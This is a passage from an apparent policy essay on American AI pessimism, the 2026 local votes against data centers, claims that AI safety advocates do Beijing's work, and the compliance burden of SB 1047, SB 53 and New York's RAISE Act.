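| Australia | 37% | 30% |
| United States | 35% | 35% |
| Netherlands | 33% | 31% |
| Canada | 32% | 32% |
| France | 31% | 33% |

The two columns come from different questions, so a change between them means little. Within each column, though, Americans answer much like people in other rich countries. In the Melbourne survey, people in nine countries, including Ireland, Finland and New Zealand, were less optimistic than Americans. Britain is a poor comparison because effective altruism began at Oxford and ControlAI is British. France is a better one, and the French were less optimistic than Americans in both surveys. The comparison is still loose, since the French can also read warnings published in the United States.

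The Melbourne researchers also found that countries differ much more in the benefits people see than in the risks they fear. Concern about harm was almost identical in advanced and emerging economies, at 79 and 78 percent. Even in China, the least worried country, 67 percent reported moderate or high concern. Rich countries differ from poorer ones mainly in that fewer people expect AI to do them much good, whereas a campaign of fear ought to show up mainly as extra fear.

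The harms people name are mostly ordinary. Across the 47 countries, 85 percent were concerned about cybersecurity, 83 percent about losing human contact, 82 percent about misinformation and 80 percent about job loss. These answers are seriously limited because the survey offered a list of 13 harms that did not include human extinction, so nobody could choose it. They still show that people have many reasons to dislike AI that don't depend on Yudkowsky's arguments.

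Americans are especially concerned about jobs. In Pew Research Center polling reported by Stanford, 64 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years and 5 percent expected it to increase them. The Forecasting Research Institute found that Americans' forecasts of AI capabilities usually differed from experts' forecasts, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71 percent of the time. People who had absorbed the message that godlike AI was imminent would presumably have expected faster progress than experts did.

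Distrust of government may also explain American pessimism about AI. Only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country Ipsos surveyed. In the Melbourne survey, 29 percent of Americans considered existing rules and safeguards adequate, compared with 69 percent of Chinese respondents, and people who considered the rules adequate were much more likely to trust AI. This is only a correlation, and general confidence in institutions could produce both answers. But if the relationship is even partly causal, a safety law that people believed in would make them more optimistic, and opponents of such laws who worry about pessimism would have a reason to support one.

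### What Chinese answers can show

Chinese respondents have less reason than Americans to be frank about a technology the government promotes, and they have probably heard less criticism of it. The second problem may be larger, because even an honest answer can reflect a public debate from which the authorities have removed the critics. High Chinese optimism is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese people would think after an open debate, and a poor standard for judging Americans, who have had one.

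But censorship can't be the whole explanation. In 2021, 70 percent of Peruvians and 65 percent of Mexicans also saw more benefits than drawbacks, and both countries have a much freer press than China. Optimism is common in countries where people have recently seen technology improve their lives, and China is one of them.

Asterisk's essay argues that the Chinese answers mix real enthusiasm with fear. More than 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and officials presented the change as inevitable. In the essay's account, that period gave rise to what the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls a "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the current opportunity will be left behind for good. The essay attributes the sale of rudimentary AI courses to more than 250,000 people in 2023 to terror of becoming obsolete. Someone with that fear might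 well agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and the survey would count the answer as optimism. The essay doesn't measure how common this fear is, but it identifies a real defect in the questions. It also cites a survey in which 95 percent of Chinese respondents were willing to accept AI and 49 percent believed it would replace jobs.

### Whether pessimism slows a country

American pessimism about AI, if real, could hurt the country regardless of its origin by leading people to refuse to use AI or vote to obstruct it.

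The evidence is mixed on whether optimistic countries will put AI to use faster. The best support is the Melbourne survey, in which more than 80 percent of employees in China, India and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. But Stanford contrasts this with data on whole populations, in which adoption rises strongly with income per person and rich, skeptical countries do well.

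Public optimism about AI is an even worse guide to which countries build the best models. Nigeria was the most optimistic country in the Melbourne survey, at 74 percent, but it is not a contender for the lead in AI. The United States was among the least optimistic in 2021 and was still producing more top-tier models than China in 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Frontier models come from a few companies with a lot of money and computing power, which don't need most Americans to like them but do need places to put their data centers.

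### The votes against data centers

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* describes a one-year moratorium on new data centers above 50 megawatts that New York Governor Hochul ordered in July.

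Public opinion can clearly slow the industry here. A local restriction may only send a developer to the next county, but each refusal leaves fewer suitable sites. A statewide moratorium is harder to avoid, and a national one, which Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, would be harder still. Anyone who thinks computing power will decide the race with China has good reason to worry about these votes.

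Fear of catastrophe seems to have had little to do with the votes against data centers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributes the results to concern about electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, and describes a fight that Black environmental organizers have waged for years. In Texas the complaint was also about taxes. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Senator-elect James Talarico campaigned to end a sales tax exemption for data centers projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented seeing billions go to data centers while officials closed schools for lack of money.

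Some of these voters probably also feared rogue AI, though the ballots don't show how many. But the reported grievances are about electricity bills, land, pollution and taxes, while the influencer campaigns that best fit Sacks's account are about superintelligence. Developers could address many of the grievances by paying for their own power or giving up a tax break. The state frontier bills do not govern where a data center goes or what its neighbors pay for electricity, so defeating those bills would not weaken this opposition.

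## The accusation that safety advocates do Beijing's work

The fight over data centers has also produced a harsher version of the claim, which holds that people who want to restrain AI are helping China, whether they know it or not. Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, put it most bluntly in *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (Washington Examiner, May 1, 2026).

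Leamer's evidence comes mainly from Chinese state media. *Global Times*, a party tabloid, complained about the "high energy consumption" of American data centers. *China Daily* warned that AI was sending American electricity bills "skyrocketing", and the broadcaster CGTN ran videos with the same message. Leamer adds that Russian and Iranian outlets were circulating nearly identical material. He also says that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects in two years. He calls the movement for a moratorium "a foreign-policy gift to Beijing".

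All of this propaganda concerns data centers, and none of it mentions SB 53, the RAISE Act or any other state frontier bill. Leamer calls anyone who opposes a data center a doomer, including people who object to their electricity bills. This lets him move from Chinese articles about power prices to asking Congress for a national AI framework that overrides contradictory state rules.

Stoll reports in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defense company Palantir, said it was hard to tell whether the American left was on China's side or just naive. Calling safety advocates naive only restates the China argument in stronger language. If they are knowingly working for China, there should be evidence of money, instructions or contact.

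The accusation combines four factual claims:

1. China would welcome slower AI development in the United States.
2. Chinese outlets and covert accounts amplify American complaints about AI.
3. Chinese money or direction lies behind the people who complain.
4. The state frontier bills came from that influence.

The evidence gets weaker from the top of this list to the bottom.

### Senator Sanders's panel

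On April 29, 2026, two days before Leamer's article appeared, Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion in the Capitol on "the existential threat of AI" and the need for international cooperation. Two of the four panelists came from China. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University, chairs a national expert committee on AI governance under China's science ministry and is a counsellor of the State Council, the country's cabinet. Zeng Yi is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and helped develop UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Fox News also listed Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology among the speakers.

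Sanders said the richest and most powerful people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes" (Bond, 2026, *China Spending Billions to Stop AI, Data Centers in U.S.*). Xue called the AI race between the United States and China "an inaccurate narrative" and argued for "safe zones" in which the two countries could cooperate on safety. His remarks appear in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), the think tank report that makes the fullest case for the accusation.

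Critics attacked the panel before it met. Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*, wrote that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". A Townhall column, *Herr Platner Is Taking Democrat Credibility Down With Him* (2026), accused Sanders of adopting "doomerist arguments" and cited critics who thought his guests served to legitimize China's approach to AI. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) went furthest, claiming that Beijing "appears to be orchestrating" a campaign against American data centers through Sanders. Its main evidence was the panel itself.

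The critics are right that Xue advises the Chinese government and is not an independent academic. His view that there is no real race suits Beijing, whether or not it is true. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the conservative Hudson Institute, made the most measured objection. He told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns but thought them overstated, and that Americans should not partner with the Chinese Communist Party in discussing them.

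However, anyone who wants China to accept limits on AI has to talk to people its government listens to. The Bitcoin Policy Institute treats the panel as the culmination of an influence campaign, yet it acknowledges that the two countries may one day have to negotiate over AI safety. Other Americans besides Sanders also meet Chinese safety experts. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing, briefed OpenAI employees at the company's headquarters in October 2026. OpenAI's president helps to fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that accuses its opponents of helping China. Neither OpenAI's meeting nor Sanders's invitation is evidence of working for Beijing.

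The panel also can't have prompted Sanders's own bill, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, because he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already introduced it on March 25. The bill would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centers across the country until Congress passed broader rules for AI. His office said it was meant to "slow down the development of AI".

Two Democratic senators attacked the bill for its likely effect without questioning anyone's loyalty. Mark Warner called it "idiocy" that would give China an edge, and John Fetterman called it "China First". This is the stronger form of the argument, and it has some force against a nationwide ban on construction. But Portuondo (2026) reported in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* that the bill had little traction in Congress. The bill also has almost nothing in common with a state law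 that requires a company to publish a safety plan.

### From the Capitol to the statehouses

Alexander Muse tried to connect the panel to state legislation. In *Beijing’s Trojan Horse* (Muse, 2026), he called the panel "a useful spectacle" and a distraction, and wrote that a coalition of nonprofits was doing the real damage in 38 state legislatures. He traced the coalition's "funding and intellectual lineage" to the same ecosystem that had given Xue and Zeng a platform. He concluded that federal preemption of state AI law was "a national security necessity". He proposed a "Manhattan Project test", a yes-or-no question meant to separate honest safety advocates from those in "de facto strategic alignment with Beijing".

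Some of the people at the panel are also behind the bills. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, part of what opponents call the Doomer Industrial Complex. But sharing a donor or a speaker with an event doesn't show that a group takes direction from the event's other guests. "Intellectual lineage" is an even looser connection, since people can arrive at the same worry independently, and Americans were writing about the risks of advanced AI long before 2026. Asking advocates a yes-or-no question about policy can't supply the missing evidence, because the answer would show what they believe and not who directs them.

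Some conservatives also reject the argument that competition with China justifies preempting state AI laws. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* warns that doing so without federal replacements would leave families dangerously vulnerable.

The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) is a better source on where state bills come from. This news report, published nine days before Leamer's article in the same publication, used public records to track two nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, in Republican-controlled Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. Encode AI sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice.

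In Nebraska the two groups hired lobbyists from the same law firm within days of each other in early January 2026 and had spent nearly $50,000 by mid-March. On January 15 a Republican introduced the bill they wanted, which would make companies that run AI chatbots submit and publish safety plans. In Utah, Encode AI gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, days before he introduced a similar bill. The group commissioned a poll there that found broad support for the bill, then used the result in mass text messages to voters. In Tennessee the two groups campaigned under the name Tennesseans for AI Safety.

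The Examiner presented all this as evidence of ties to the American left. Encode AI's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, eBay's founder. Nick Beckstead, the head of the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, the foundation financed by Dustin Moskovitz. Encode AI told the newspaper that it was nonpartisan and worked with both parties. The Secure AI Project said public support for guardrails probably explained why so many elected officials approached it.

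The report never mentions China. That doesn't rule out a Chinese connection, because the reporters may not have looked for one and the Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. But a hostile newspaper went through the lobbying and campaign finance records and found American donors, hired lobbyists and polls, as it would in most campaigns for a state law. Republicans sponsored the bills in all three states.

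### What Chinese outlets and accounts have done

The evidence that China would welcome slower American AI is strong, though mostly indirect. Xi Jinping has called AI a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technology. Chinese state media condemn American data centers in English, while the Chinese state pays up to half the energy costs of data centers in China. But the policies that might slow American AI differ greatly, and a Chinese official might be delighted by a ban on data centers but not care whether OpenAI has to report safety incidents to California.

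Chinese outlets undoubtedly amplify American complaints, since they do it under their own names, but what they publish is mostly accurate. The best-known survey of this activity comes from Alethea, a Washington company that tracks influence campaigns. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, examined the survey's examples and found that nearly all of them translated, reposted or reworked American journalism. Chinese articles about household power costs, for example, repeated reporting by Reuters and the *New York Times*. Alethea didn't dispute this. It told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact" and that suggesting otherwise would be dishonest.

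OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes covert activity by two groups of ChatGPT accounts, since banned, that probably originated in China. The operators of the first group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", asked in Chinese for short English comments and comic strips in which data centers raised ordinary families' electricity bills. Fake accounts then posted the results on X, next to links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The second group produced cartoons and comments against American tariffs.

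Neither campaign reached many people. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread, and most of the posts it found had little or no visible engagement. OpenAI has an interest in discrediting opponents of data centers, so its admission that the operation failed is more credible than the same statement from a neutral party.

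*China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) describes a larger set of accounts that X's safety team reported in August. Of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations, about 200, or one in a thousand, were posting about American AI and energy policy. Walker also cites a University of Pennsylvania survey in which 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points in about five months. Posts that hardly anyone read could not have caused that increase.

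The people who run these accounts also showed little interest in safety legislation. The posts that OpenAI and X described were about electricity bills, the power grid, tariffs and the alleged greed of data center owners. Neither company reported a post about a frontier AI bill or human extinction.

### The search for Chinese money

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report is the most serious attempt to show that foreign money is behind the opposition. Sam Lyman, who wrote it, had been a senior adviser to Bessent at the Treasury and, before that, public policy director of a company that builds AI infrastructure. Most of his sources are public, including tax filings and lists of grants, so readers can check them whatever they think of his motives.

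His best evidence concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. The *New York Times* reported in 2023 that Singham financed a network of nonprofits whose output closely followed Chinese government positions, and that the network had supplied about a quarter of the antiwar group CodePink's budget. CodePink has since campaigned against American data centers, and the Tricontinental Institute, another member of the network, has argued against American chip controls since 2021. In a second report in June, the institute credited the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which it describes as the network's political arm, with campaigns that delayed, shrank or blocked about $23.6 billion of data center projects in 14 states.

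This is substantial evidence that a donor sympathetic to Beijing funds some opposition to data centers, but weaker evidence that the Chinese government does. For the government link, Lyman relies on a chargesheet in which the Delhi Police called the Chinese government the "ultimate paymaster" in a case about an Indian news site. A chargesheet is a police accusation, but in the conclusion Lyman describes the link as "judicially identified". Senator Tom Cotton went further and told the Justice Department that "various investigations" had found the link.

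In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) doubts that even the socialist groups had much effect. Masley, a writer who favors building data centers and regrets the backlash, found that these groups had blocked projects in only one or two places, with the help of many angry residents, and that local opposition was far greater than everything the reports attributed to foreigners.

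Lyman writes that six charitable vehicles with foreign ties gave more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. This is the largest number in his report, and it has nothing to do with China. The main donors he names are Hansjörg Wyss, who is Swiss, and the Oak Foundation of the British businessman Alan Parker. The money went to many causes, mostly environmental ones. He also cites a study that put foreign donations to 12 organizations that oppose data centers at $39 million, mostly from Switzerland, Britain and Denmark. Bond's article for Newsmax nevertheless appeared under a headline about China spending billions.

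Lyman does not claim to have proved coordination. He leaves that question to the tax authorities, the intelligence agencies and those who enforce the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register. His report also has no evidence about the state frontier bills. Its section on state and local policy covers only data center moratoriums, including one in Maine that the governor vetoed on April 24. A week later, Leamer's article still described Maine as "poised to enact" it.

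Accusers can easily claim more than their evidence supports. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the lead investor in a planned 40,000-acre data center in Utah, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organizers of protests against the project were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had "no evidence", and he now faces a defamation lawsuit, as Richards recounts.

### Letters from Congress and warnings from the administration

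Republicans in Congress took up Lyman's report within weeks. On June 4 the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and the president's science advisers for a briefing on what they called strong evidence of foreign influence campaigns. David Sacks was one of the recipients, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. On June 10 a letter from Senator Cotton's office (2026) asked the Justice Department for a full investigation. Six House members made a similar request on July 21, in a letter from Representative Gooden's office (2026).

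These letters don't add much evidence. They request investigations but don't report the results of any, and they depend heavily on the same source. Cotton's letter has two footnotes, one to Lyman's report and one to the 2023 *New York Times* investigation. Portuondo observed that the reports behind the House committee's letter did not establish direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns. Cotton himself said that nobody in Singham's network had faced charges under the foreign agents law. The Justice Department may still find more evidence. Gooden's letter cites a Fox News report that the department had opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups.

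When asked in June whether he was worried that China was funding the movement against data centers, President Trump said, "No, I'm not worried about it." By September 14 he was writing of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that he said only China was happy about. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) reported that the Justice Department warned that week that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public, even at a demonstration, must notify the government. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration was also attacking effective altruists for promoting AI "doom". Trump's posts attacked people who say AI will destroy the world and people who say data centers are bad for their neighborhoods as if they were one movement.

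### Where the accused stand on export controls

Many of the people whom opponents call doomers want to deny China the chips it needs. They include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jason Matheny, who helped to shape the export controls of 2022. Beijing clearly opposes chip controls and seems to care about them more than any other question. Its state media campaign against them, and Xue himself has argued on CGTN that they were counterproductive. A group that took direction from Beijing would be expected to oppose the controls, or at least to keep quiet about them. Singham's network does oppose them, unlike the best-known safety advocates, and one of its outlets has also attacked Anthropic's Claude models.

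Support for export controls does not prove that a person's other proposals are harmless. Someone could help keep chips out of China and still mistakenly sponsor a law that slowed American companies more than its benefits justified. Pointing to support for export controls answers the accusation of disloyalty, but the claim about the consequences of those other proposals needs a separate answer.

Some rules for developers would hurt China by making American AI harder to steal. At an April House hearing on Chinese theft of American AI, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, asked Congress for security standards for frontier laboratories. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their largest models against unauthorized access.

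### What a rival's approval can show

Even if China did welcome a particular bill, that would be a poor reason to reject it. China's approval would depend on what it expected to gain, and a gain for China is not always a loss for the United States. Both countries could be better off if an American laboratory avoided a disaster. In the earlier inequality, Chinese approval might be evidence that *q*, the added chance of losing the lead, is above zero, but it is not evidence about *p* × *r* × *D*, the harm the bill would prevent.

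Approval is also an unreliable signal, because influence operators look for whatever already divides Americans. OpenAI describes the two campaigns this way. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese accounts would post about electricity prices nine times out of ten whether or not data centers raised them. The posts would then be no evidence of whether the complaint was justified.

The accusers' standard would also apply to people they don't want to accuse. The operators of OpenAI's second group attacked American tariffs, so every American who opposes tariffs would be doing Beijing's work. So would Sacks, who pushed for looser chip controls, which China's state media also want. Beijing's preference doesn't show whether he is right about the effect of chip sales.

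Payments from a Chinese state body to an advocacy group would be better evidence that Beijing directs the group, as would instructions, shared drafts, or a sudden change in the group's position after the money arrived. To show that Beijing was behind a state bill on frontier AI, investigators would need to trace its text, its sponsors or the groups that lobbied for it to a Chinese state body. To show that a bill helps China without anyone intending it, an opponent would need to estimate how long it delays American developers and compare that delay with their lead over China.

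## Whether state frontier laws slow American developers

A law can delay an AI developer by costing it money or by taking up the time of people who would otherwise build models. It can also require the company to wait before a release, or worry its lawyers enough that they advise waiting even when the law doesn't require it. The extent of these delays depends on the law's wording. SB 1047, as the legislature passed it, was much more demanding than SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, so an objection that was sound in 2024 may be weak against the later two.

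### The three texts compared

All three texts use computing power to decide which models they cover. The final SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. It also covered companies that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

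SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but has no cost test. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The full statute is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The amended RAISE Act, printed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same two thresholds.

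| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Audits and main penalties from January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the full duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
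| Safety plan | Required before training | Published and reviewed yearly | Published and reviewed yearly |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Limit on release | No release at an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | None, but a report is due by release day | None, but a report is due by release day, and an ownership filing and fee before operating |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
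| Highest fine | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. The law does not specify which tests to run or what result is good enough.

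Smaller companies with a frontier model have much less to do. They must publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and report serious incidents. The fines for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers.

Much of what California's SB 53 requires was already normal practice. Legislators wrote into the law that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A developer can also meet the law's reporting requirement with a system card, the document large companies usually publish with a new model.

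New York nearly enacted heavier requirements. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by another law firm, lists provisions the amendments removed: a yearly outside audit, the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million. The amendments also removed a clause that could have brought smaller companies under the law by covering models made by distillation, the training of one model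 on another's outputs.

### Duties that could hold up a release

SB 1047 could have delayed a release. The bill required developers, before releasing a model, to assess whether it could cause critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers would not have needed the state's permission, and their first statement of compliance would have been due within 30 days after release. But the attorney general could have sought an injunction, and no court had decided what "unreasonable risk" meant in this setting, so a cautious company might well have run another month of tests.

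SB 53 has nothing comparable. The report on a new model is due "before, or concurrently with" its release, so a company can publish both at the same time. The law can still cause delay indirectly, because a developer has to comply with its own framework. If it has promised there to withhold a model until the model passes a certain test, it can be fined for breaking that promise. But the developer writes the framework itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The more realistic worry is that companies will promise less now that their promises are enforceable.

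The RAISE Act comes closer to requiring permission to operate. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until it has filed a statement of who owns it and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The act gives the regulator no express power to refuse a properly completed statement. The fine for operating without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus the unpaid fees. Companies able to train frontier models can presumably file on time, without delaying their work.

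A better reason for concern about New York is that the burden could grow without another vote. The act lets an office in the Department of Financial Services write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Cooley notes that California's law grants no similar power. The New York office could make a light duty heavy, but the additions the act mentions all concern reporting and publication, and a ban on releases would be hard to justify as either.

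### The objections to SB 1047

The strongest argument against SB 1047 was about liability. If a violation harmed people or property, or imminently threatened public safety, the state could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the maximum fines would be $100 million and $300 million. The state could also seek damages, including punitive damages. The bill voided contracts that shifted liability to customers and let courts look past corporate structures set up to avoid paying.

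The standard of care was also uncertain. A court could consider whether a developer's safety protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of its competitors. One very careful laboratory might therefore raise the standard for everyone else, and a company could not know in advance how far. The bill's defenders could correctly reply that courts have always judged negligence this way, including in other dangerous industries, but companies in those industries have decades of cases to guide them.

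Audits were a smaller problem. From 2026 a developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, show it unredacted material and publish a redacted version of its report. Few organizations could have done that work well. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says that two years later California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI. But the yearly audit did not have to come before a release, so it would mainly have cost developers money and exposed their secrets to another group of people.

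The shutdown requirement was less demanding than it sounded, because the final text required developers to be able to stop only the training and the copies that they controlled. This addressed critics' question of how a developer could shut down an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, after strangers had copied it. Developers also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. A company that runs its models on its own or rented servers can already stop them.

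Open-weight developers had a more serious complaint, which the final text did not resolve. A developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail how the developer tested for the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. Anyone with the weights can try to remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. The duty of care extended to modified copies until somebody else's fine-tuning was large enough to make that person the developer. The clause on smaller fine-tuning jobs was also poorly drafted. Read literally, it covered only those that cost more than $10 million, which was surely not the intention. A lawyer at Meta, which published its models' weights, would have had good reason to advise delay.

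For a developer to be liable, its model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm, and the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The problem also did not affect releases that keep the weights private, since the company then controls what users can change. Still, SB 1047 would probably have discouraged some open releases of the largest models.

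The claim that the bill would catch start-ups was weaker, because a company that spends more than $100 million on computing for one model is not small in the ordinary sense. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million floor would have stayed, adjusted for inflation. The floor would also have exempted more companies over time, because a run of 10²⁶ operations that costs $100 million today will cost less later. The greater risk to start-ups was indirect. Many of them build on other companies' open-weight models and would have lost access to new ones if those companies had stopped publishing them.

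Some criticisms of California's SB 1047 were out of date by the time the legislature voted. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, describes a new state entity that would oversee the development of powerful models. The bill that passed had a nine-member board inside an existing agency, and the board's work included approving updated thresholds. The text was still changing in June, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed it in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), after the Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1. In its letter of August 2, a16z attacked a perjury clause, but the final bill's requirement that a senior officer sign a statement of compliance did not mention perjury.

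Few of these objections apply to the laws that followed. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 dropped liability provisions and became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires an audit or a shutdown capability, or holds developers responsible for what other people do to a downloaded model.

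The objection about start-ups is still partly valid. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations has no cost floor, so it will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. When a developer modifies an existing model, the operations used in the original training run also count towards the threshold. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the New York act covers them. However, a covered company has only the basic duties until it earns $500 million a year.

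Audit requirements may also return. In 2026, California adopted laws that set what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). If such audits become compulsory for frontier developers, the 2024 arguments about cost and confidentiality will be relevant again.

### What compliance costs

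The best-known estimate comes from Scott Alexander's essay "Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China", on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He expected the next round of safety proposals to include outside audits and a way to verify the location of AI chips. He wrote that these "don't seem order-of-magnitude worse than the current bills" and put the extra cost at "Maybe another 1%", which implies that he thought the current bills cost something similar.

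Alexander admitted that he did not know the exact details of the future rules, so his number is a guess. One commenter on the essay called it far too low, because verifying where chips are would mean redesigning how companies sell them and how data centers work. Another pointed out that safety advocates often ask for a cap on the computing used in training, which would burden a company more each year as its stock of chips grew. Both objections are reasonable grounds for distrusting the 1 percent figure as a forecast, but they concern proposals that are not in any of the three state texts, so they don't show what SB 53 costs today.

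A rough calculation is more useful here than a single percentage. Take a developer that spends $1 billion a year on training. Suppose it employs 20 people full time on compliance at $500,000 each, pays outside evaluators $4 million, and spends $1 million on lawyers and filings. These are invented figures, meant to be on the generous side. The total is $15 million a year:

$15 million ÷ $1,000 million = 1.5 percent.

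If progress were proportional to spending, the company would lose 1.5 percent of a year's progress, or about five and a half days. The same $15 million expense would set back a developer with a $10 billion training budget by about half a day, and one with a $200 million budget by 27 days. The burden is therefore heaviest on the smallest companies above the revenue line, as opponents of regulation usually say, though such a company might also need fewer people.

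Only new work counts as a cost of the law. If the developer in the example already did two-thirds of this work, as SB 53's finding about voluntary frameworks suggests it might, the law would cost it $5 million, or less than two days a year. The fines hardly change the result, because the most California can recover for one violation of SB 53 is a tenth of 1 percent of this company's training budget. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost the company a tenth of what it spent on computing for the model.

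The calculation leaves out delays that money can't prevent. If a company needs the same few researchers to finish a model and to assess it, a two-week assessment delays the release by two weeks, however little it costs. The company can still use the model internally and train the next one in the meantime, so a delayed release doesn't necessarily delay research.

Europe is the opponents' best example of unintended harm from regulation. Alexander thought it was too early to know whether safety rules would slow America or speed it up relative to China. A commenter replied that the European Union had made the same claim for its AI Act, which many people now blame for Europe's weak AI industry. Another asked for evidence that the act was responsible, rather than the economic, cultural and regulatory conditions that had held back European technology companies in general. It is hard to settle which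 was responsible, and the act also covers many uses of AI that SB 53 does not, so its record is at most a warning about where state law might go.

### The first year of SB 53

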